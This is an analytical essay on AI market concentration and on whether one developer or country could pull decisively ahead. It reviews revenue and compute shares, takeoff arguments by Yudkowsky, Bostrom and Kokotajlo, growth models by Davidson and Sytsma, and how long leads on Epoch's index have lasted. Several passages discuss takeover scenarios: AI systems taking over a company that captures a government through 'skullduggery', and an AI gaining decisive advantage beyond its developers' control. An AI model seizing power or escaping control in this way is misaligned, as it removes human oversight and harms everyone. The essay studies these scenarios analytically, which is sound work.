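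The usage figure is also hard to interpret. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, so it covers customers who can easily switch between them. It leaves out the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

By country, the concentration index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 4,000 in 2025, when Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%. It reached 5,539 in 2026, but that figure is based on only 23 models, so the true rise may be smaller.

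Revenue is much more concentrated than the number of models suggests. At the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, received 30%. OpenAI's share has since fallen. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in September, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026).

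Neither figure is confirmed. If both are about right, and all other developers together earned another $65 billion, the index would be at least 2,280, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. By revenue, AI now looks more like a market with two large firms than one with a single leader.

### Who controls the compute

Cloud companies own much of the compute that AI developers use, and three of them have 63% of the cloud market. Akimitsu treats cloud revenue as only a rough measure of compute capacity, and that revenue also includes money from ordinary websites and data storage. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Much of that money pays for data centres, though Amazon also builds warehouses.

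OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies that build competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. This is a real danger for a developer with a single supplier, but a smaller one for a developer that can move its work elsewhere.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of specialised AI chips, which matches Nvidia's position. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory.

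This concentration does not by itself favour any one developer, because Nvidia and TSMC sell to many of them. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's production, every developer that relies on it would have trouble expanding. A supplier would reduce competition among developers if it refused to sell to some of them or gave its own models first use of scarce chips. Google is in the best position to do this, because it designs its own AI chips, rents them to other developers and trains frontier models. But Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips also give Nvidia a competitor.

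### Falling prices and new entrants

AI prices have fallen quickly, as they would in a competitive market. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that a quality-adjusted OECD price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The same paper adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task, so customers may pay more in total.

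OpenAI's price for its newest model, however, rose from $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025 to $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Astra is a much better model, so the increase does not contradict the OECD index. But it suggests that competition mainly lowers the price of capabilities that several developers already offer, while the few with the best models can still charge more.

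New companies have also reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in the world. Korinek and Vipra see this as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, though xAI also had close ties to Musk's social network X. Few people can spend that much, so xAI's success is better evidence that a billionaire can enter the market than that an ordinary start-up can.

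Goldstein and Salib think a company can enter the market much more cheaply if it stays slightly behind the leaders. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, excluding earlier research. GPT-4, a weaker model, cost over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. A follower only six months behind therefore needs another way to cut costs, and Goldstein and Salib argue that a slightly weaker model takes far less compute.

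Cheap models from such followers already account for a large share of use. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Their developers' share of revenue is probably much smaller, because anyone can run an open-weight model and compete to sell access to it. So OpenAI and Anthropic can take most of the revenue even when people use other companies' models heavily.

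A developer may also keep its customers after it loses its lead. The economic consultancy Fideres argues in *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script* that businesses find it hard to switch models once they have built their software and trained their staff around one. That would give the developer market power even without the best model.

### What could reduce the number of firms

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much a competitive one costs to build. In "Generic AI", models are cheap to build and largely interchangeable, like medicines whose patents have expired. In "Brent Crude AI", they are also largely interchangeable, but so expensive that only very large companies can build them. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are cheap to build and serve many separate niches, as in Sutton's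 example of the flowmeter industry. In "Big AI", models remain different and expensive, and a few companies earn large profits.

Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the current valuations of frontier developers, while suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios. If he is right, investors are betting on a concentrated market, and many developers could run out of money if those investors are wrong.

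Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals (Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). After the panic of 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of American railway track went bankrupt. Bankers reorganised and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. In AI, a crash would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which can pay for research out of its advertising profits.

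Even so, there were seven railway groups rather than one, and the difference between one firm and a few is also large in economic theory. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a simple model in which a firm's profit margin is roughly a monopolist's margin divided by the number of firms. Going from one firm to three removes two-thirds of the monopoly margin, while going from ten to twenty-five removes only another 6% of it. Three developers may therefore be enough to keep prices fairly low, as long as they do not collude. A customer or government that one of them refuses to serve can also go to another.

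To turn an oligopoly into a monopoly, the leader would have to buy the other firms, drive them out of business or leave them too far behind to compete. Competition authorities can block a merger, and rivals with rich owners can survive years of losses. Korinek and Vipra describe one way around both obstacles. A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to speed up its AI research, and its lead may keep growing unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

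## The case that one project could pull away

The idea that a lead in AI could compound is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Later writers disagree about how fast this might happen and how well the leader would have to guard its discoveries.

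### A fast takeoff in one place

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single AI system might rise far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. People have invented writing, science and computers, but these left the human brain much as it was. An AI that could rewrite its own program would also be improving its ability to make further improvements. On this view, Douglas Engelbart's computer-tools project didn't lead to runaway improvement because its tools made people only slightly better at inventing tools.

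Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died out. When the average was above one by less than a tenth of a percent, the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. Suppose each improvement to an AI system makes possible 0.99 further improvements of the same size. One improvement then leads to about 100 in total, and progress stops. If the number is 1.01, progress continues until something else limits it. Two projects could therefore be almost equally good, and one could keep improving long after the other stops.

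He also expected the jump to stay within one project, partly because AI systems of different designs could not easily swap improvements. This looks wrong for today's systems, since most frontier models are transformers and developers can use distillation to train one model on another's outputs. Training a frontier model also takes weeks or months on a very large number of chips, so a jump within hours seems unlikely unless an AI system could improve itself greatly without a new training run.

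Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends less on one particular speed. He compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the second project is behind the first. He describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. Later the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. The system's ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, but growth slows if recalcitrance rises quickly enough.

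Bostrom expects a single winner if the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, because the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. If it lasted months or a few years, he thinks either could happen.

Suppose the second project begins its takeoff six months after the first. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable when the second starts. If it doubles every week, the leader has doubled 26 times and is about 67 million times as capable, unless it has hit some limit. By this standard, today's leads of a few months would be more than long enough for one project to pull away in a takeoff of weeks, but far too short in a takeoff of ten years.

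### Hoarded ideas in a gradual takeoff

Many people who reject a sudden takeoff also reject the idea of a single winner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument but still gave a chance of at least 30% that one AI project or system would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

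He starts from the claim that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would be enough.

Hanson and others object that, to pull away, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that it would only have to keep more secrets than anyone else. Suppose a leading project finds 12 ideas a year and nine rivals find 10 each. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader can use 102 new ideas a year and each rival can use 90. The leader's advantage grows by 12 ideas a year, even though it finds fewer than one in eight of the world's new ideas.

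Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point and live for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He doubted leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial machines from spreading, but he argued a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. He also thought rivals would find it harder to pool their research than to organise a trade embargo.

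A few months later he found what he called a "big mistake", which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, rivals gain 90 ideas a year, so a leader with 90 secret ideas is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, rivals gain 900 ideas a year, and the same 90 secret ideas put the leader only five weeks ahead.

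The review compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The cars stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Staying three years ahead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

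Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He still believes that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in a takeoff this fast, and that such leads are reasonably common today. He also thinks that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

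The correction seems right, and it removes much of the support for his original 30%. Faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. For example, a project that is three years ahead but needs to be 30 years ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster and the project has the same number of secrets, it is about four months ahead and needs three years, which is still a tenth. To get closer to the lead it needs, the project must produce much more of its progress in-house than its rivals do.

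One commenter asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". If it does, the original argument still partly holds, because the leader's stock of secret ideas can keep growing even while its lead in time shrinks.

The review also narrows the disagreement with Christiano, who accepted that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company that gained control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery" would not have to fight it. He usually imagines that AI systems have taken over the company by then.

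### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate the world simply by growing faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether this could happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI and robots that can do all the mental and physical work people do.

At present, a country that doubles its output cannot quickly double its workforce. With AGI it could spend the extra output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Davidson therefore expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. He illustrates this with the equation

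*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly output speeds up growth.

Suppose one country produces 2 units and another produces 1, and each grows by 1% a year for every unit it currently produces. At first they grow at 2% and 1%. The first country produces three times as much as the second after 25 years, six times as much after 40 and about 50 times as much after 49. Real growth would have to slow before year 50, when the equation gives infinite output for the first country. If both countries grew at the same constant rate, the first would continue to produce twice as much as the second.

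Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or group of countries would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. He thinks the United States could pass half alone. He reasons that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during its industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain's rise took well over a century and left it with only about a tenth of world output, so it is weak evidence that a country can pass half.

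A country that stopped trading would also lose access to essential products, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks it might accept this. Even if its output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level, an economy doubling every year or faster could soon make up the loss.

He finds technological diffusion much harder to dismiss. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time, made similar models easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by helping foreign factories build robots and other new machines, which would put much of the new technology abroad.

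Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized control of the US government might also try. He thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

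A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit or replace. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. Taking people out of the research would stop some leaks, but a rival could still buy a product and take it apart. The quality of the rival's own AI also matters, because AI that speeds up invention would probably speed up copying too.

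### Three gaps between two blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, uses a mathematical model to examine when an AI lead would shrink and when it would grow. The model has two blocs, each a country or a group of countries. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the economic effects of its lead keep widening that lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This advantage would not by itself let the leader conquer or coerce anyone.

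Sytsma follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- the technology gap *x*, or how much better the leader's AI is;
- the deployment gap *z*, or how much more work AI does in the leader's economy;
- the hardware gap *h*, or how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.

He measures the gaps on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. At the start, the leader enjoys a temporary head start in all three. After that head start fades, the yearly changes are:

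change in *x* = *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

change in *h* = *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

Here *y* is the income gap, and the other letters show how strongly each gap affects the others.

The most important number is *λ*₁, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If the follower copies quickly, *λ*₁ is negative and the gap tends to close. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve about every five years. A negative *λ*₁ has the same effect as the spillover rate in the simple gap model above. But if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, *λ*₁ is positive and the gap widens by itself.

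In Sytsma's simulations, *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are always negative because followers tend to catch up in using AI and building hardware. *β* measures how much the leader's AI improves because more people and firms use it, and *ρ* measures how much use of that AI grows because it improves. *μ* measures how much the leader's higher income adds to its hardware.

When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, an extra term slows the growth of *z*. The leader also learns only from the AI it can run, so *h* replaces *z* in the equation for technology.

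If investors respond at once and hardware is plentiful, the income gap *y* is *x* + *z*. If they respond slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds more factories and equipment. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but when hardware is plentiful it does not change whether the lead eventually shrinks or grows.

### Three ways for the lead to grow

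The lead can grow because research reinforces itself. If *λ*₁ is 0.35, the technology gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, doubles about every two years, even without the other feedbacks. A leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's would have AI four times as good after two years and 16 times as good after four.

The lead can also grow because wide use improves the technology, even if the follower copies quickly. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if

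*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ < 0 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ > *βρ*

The condition on the sum means that, on balance, the technology and deployment gaps tend to shrink by themselves. The condition on the products means that they shrink fast enough to outweigh the boost each gives the other. Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.2 a year, so *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

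Finally, the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, use the hardware to run more AI, and learn from that use. When hardware is scarce, the lead grows if

*βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*)

One of Sytsma's illustrations shows how much hardware matters. It sets all three *λ*s at −0.15, *β* at 0.2, *ρ* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, *βρ* is 0.08 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.0225, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, *βμ* is 0.01 and the other side of the comparison is 0.015, so the lead slowly shrinks. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back, but if *μ* rises to 0.1, the two sides become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the lead grows despite the shortage.

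Sytsma treats a *μ* of 0.1 as roughly equivalent to spending 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. His lowest value, 0.003, corresponds roughly to what the world spends on cloud computing today.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these numbers for AGI, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

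| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but income gap is below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge regardless of the length of the head start, and a longer head start mostly makes the growing leads larger. To become 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware each year, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

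The hundredfold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. Self-reinforcing research was present in 1,942 of them, or 96%. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove two. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

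Sytsma also tested two policies the follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 92.8% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 11.5% of the cases with it. The strongest version of containment did so in 19.3% and 0.8% of those cases, respectively.

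Strong denial worked better when the follower began it earlier, at a much smaller gap, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing research. When denial began at a fivefold gap and failed to prevent a hundredfold one, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing research and 6.9 years without it.

### What the percentages mean

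These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for *λ*₁, so they are not probabilities of real-world outcomes. He drew *λ*₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes research self-reinforcing in about five draws out of eight. In all of those draws the lead grows, because nothing else in his ranges is strong enough to reverse it. The central disagreement is whether AI research will reinforce itself faster than rivals can copy, and each run of the model takes an answer to that question as an input.

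The results are more useful when split by whether research becomes self-reinforcing. It should have done so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gives self-reinforcing research a 10% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs. Someone who gives it a 50% chance would get about 42%. Both estimates still use the same ranges for all the other inputs.

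The term "decisive economic advantage" can also mislead. Sytsma applies it to every run in which the lead is growing, but in the runs where the lead stays below the hundredfold mark, the leader is on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. The United States has a much larger lead over many countries that can still make their own decisions.

Some of the other ranges also favour a growing lead. Sytsma drew *β* and *ρ* evenly from 0 to 1 because he had no historical evidence for either. Their product is 0.25 at the midpoints of those ranges. In the runs where copying wins, *λ*₁*λ*₂ is typically only about 0.03, so the development flywheel would usually widen the lead if hardware were plentiful. But a growing leader soon runs short of hardware, so the flywheel rarely produces a hundredfold gap.

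The longest head starts give the leader a very large advantage before any feedback. At the middle of the range, a two-year head start makes the leader's AI about 2.7 times as good as the follower's and its deployment 2.7 times as large. With fast investment and enough hardware, these advantages alone would make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower. Much of the extra divergence in the 24-month runs therefore comes from the assumed starting advantage.

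The upper limit for *λ*₁ has a different problem. It seems too low when the gap between leader and follower is small and too high when the gap is large. Sytsma starts from an estimate that six months of software progress improves AI as much as doubling compute. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for technology in general, and that three-quarters of the leader's gain leaks to the follower. This gives about 0.5 a year, which is the yearly growth of the gap itself. But the model multiplies *λ*₁ by the size of the gap to get that growth, so the two match only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's AI is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

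The denial policy also did poorly partly because of the strength he chose for it. The strong version lowers *λ*₁ by 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only if that value is below 0.06, which is true of only about one in eight of the self-reinforcing draws. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research, or that helped the follower copy it, might work much better. The 92.8% success rate without self-reinforcing research comes from only about 80 runs.

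Sytsma also assumes that the speed of copying stays constant as the gap grows. He notes that if followers copied faster when they had more to copy, a lead that grows without limit in the model could instead level off at a very large size. The model leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs, so its results do not test Hanson's view that a leader's need to trade will spread its inventions.

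The model gives more direct support for one bloc pulling away than for one company doing so, because the United States could pull away from China while American developers stayed close to one another.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, although he finds that one project could still gain a decisive economic advantage without this assumption. He assumes too that AI works reliably and stays under human control, so his model leaves out the outcome that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom most, in which the AI system itself gains the decisive advantage and its developer loses control along with everyone else.

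## How long AI leads have lasted since 2023

Nobody has measured most of the feedbacks in Sytsma's model, but there are records of how long past leads lasted. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and mid-2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted less than a third as long, according to Epoch AI.

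The Decoder suggests two explanations for GPT-4's year-long lead. GPT-4 was exceptionally good for its time, and competition has become much fiercer since. These explanations are hard to separate using the index because its data begin in January 2023. GPT-4's lead is the only year-long one it records, and nobody can use it to check whether such leads were normal before then.

The seven-week figure is also the median time a model stayed in first place, not a company. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model replaced OpenAI's own o3 in first place, so the company kept its lead. If one company released a slightly better model every seven weeks and no rival ever passed it, the median would still be seven weeks.

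### First place by company

The table below groups the record holders by company. It uses release dates and ends on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Company | Model that took first place | Date | Days the company stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
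| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | less than 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 124 |
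| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |

First place passed from one company to another 11 times up to June 2026. In the other changes of first place, a newer OpenAI model replaced an older one. OpenAI was first on 1,014 of the 1,269 days (80%), Anthropic on 210 and Google DeepMind on 45. OpenAI's share is still above 70% if GPT-4's first year is excluded. OpenAI's median stay in first place was about five months, compared with about one month for its rivals.

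This count weakens Sacks's claim that five American companies kept passing one another, but does not refute it. Only three of the five were ever first by this count, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind stayed there for three months. However, OpenAI lost first place six times, so being ahead did not stop others from catching up.

Accounts of constant upheaval often rely on measures other than model scores, and a company can lose customers while it has the highest-scoring model. *AI's endless game of thrones*, published by Axios in the spring of 2026, described market leaders as "crowned — and dethroned — every few months", with OpenAI giving way to Google and Google to Anthropic. OpenAI had been first on Epoch's index since December, apart from part of one day, but Google had taken some of its consumer market and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue from businesses.

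The count by company is also less exact than it looks in the table, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when new results arrive. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, according to ProPakistani. The next month, Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it was tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. In the table Epoch published with its analysis of GPT-4's lead, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0. By those scores, Anthropic never led that summer, and OpenAI's share of days in first place rises to 87%.

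Other revisions would reduce OpenAI's time in first place. In the table from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of open-weight models, xAI's Grok 4 scores a sixth of a point above o3, which would make xAI the leader for four weeks in the summer of 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores above GPT-5.3 Codex, which would give Google the lead for two weeks in early 2026. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, with data to about December 2025, GPT-5.2 is two points below Gemini 3 Pro instead of slightly above it. Even with all these changes, OpenAI would still have been first on 72% of the days. The finding that OpenAI led for most of the period is therefore fairly secure, but the exact number of lead changes and the claim that only three companies have ever led are not.

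### How far behind the followers are

How long a company stays in first place depends only on its best rival, but followers further back determine how many developers could take over if the leaders slowed down or stopped selling access.

Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by an average of four months and eight points from January to May 2026. At the trend rate, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. That is longer than the four-month lag mostly because of how Epoch AI decides when one model has caught up with another.

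For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up.

Suppose an open-weight model scores 151 and a closed model released four months ago scores 154. The closed model is probably better, but if the open-weight model comes out ahead in 6% of the recalculations, Epoch counts it as no more than four months behind. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to what the trend implies.

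The stricter figure better estimates how long a leader has before an open-weight model matches it. The four-month figure is the time until the data can no longer rule out a match. The 90% confidence interval for the average gap is 7 to 11 points.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. For this estimate, Epoch AI used a different rule, counting two models as equal if their scores were within one point. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month and four-month averages mostly describe the same models under different rules and over different periods. The difference between the averages doesn't show that Chinese developers are three months behind other open-weight developers. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute has put the lag at four to seven months.

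Companies also differ widely, which averages don't show. The next table uses scores Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026 to compare each model with GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest scorer in that edition, as of 16 June. The last column gives the time since any model first passed the lower-scoring model's score.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
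| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.3 |

The lag in months changes in jumps, because the best score stays flat until someone releases a better model. If DeepSeek's model had scored a third of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have fallen from ten months to eight. Fable 5's lag of almost two months is similarly misleading, since its score is almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro's.

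The gap between the three leading American companies and other American companies has changed over time. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of the best model then available, but xAI later fell behind. Nine months later Grok 4.3 Beta scored less than two points higher than Grok 4, while the best score had risen by almost 11 points.

Meta fell behind, then made up most of the gap. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored about 133 on the index, a score the best models had passed by October 2024. Meta then went a year without a better model on the index, so by early April 2026 it was at least 17 months behind. The release of Muse Spark immediately cut this lag to about four months. A company that seems to have stopped competing may be working on its next model, and its lag just before a release exaggerates how far behind it is.

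### What the index misses

A benchmark stops separating models once they can solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI relates a model's index score to its benchmark result with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose every two points on the index double the odds that a model solves a question. On a test where the weaker of two models solves half the questions, a model two points better solves 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 98.5%, the better one solves 99.2%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

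The index partly corrects for this by giving credit for harder benchmarks. But that correction only works if people write harder benchmarks before models nearly solve the existing ones. If the best models improve faster than the tests, the gap between those models will look smaller than it is or be too uncertain to measure.

Good tests of a new ability can also take time to build. Epoch's EBR-bench has models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. As of July 2026, Epoch had found little evidence that they do. A developer that solved this problem first might gain an advantage that the other benchmarks would barely show.

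Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suggests that open-weight developers may tune more aggressively to public tests. If so, open-weight models lag by more than six months.

Closed developers also choose which results to advertise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed all the comparisons in the announcement and found that the two companies' top scores were similar in most of them, although OpenAI's models reached a given score at much lower cost.

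Safeguards can also lower a model's score. If a question to Fable 5 set off a safety filter, testers using Anthropic's developer interface got a refusal. They could count this as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded such substitutions on about 8% of its tasks. If Fable would have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus solved 60%, the substitutions would lower Fable's score by 1.6 percentage points, enough to change the order of the top models.

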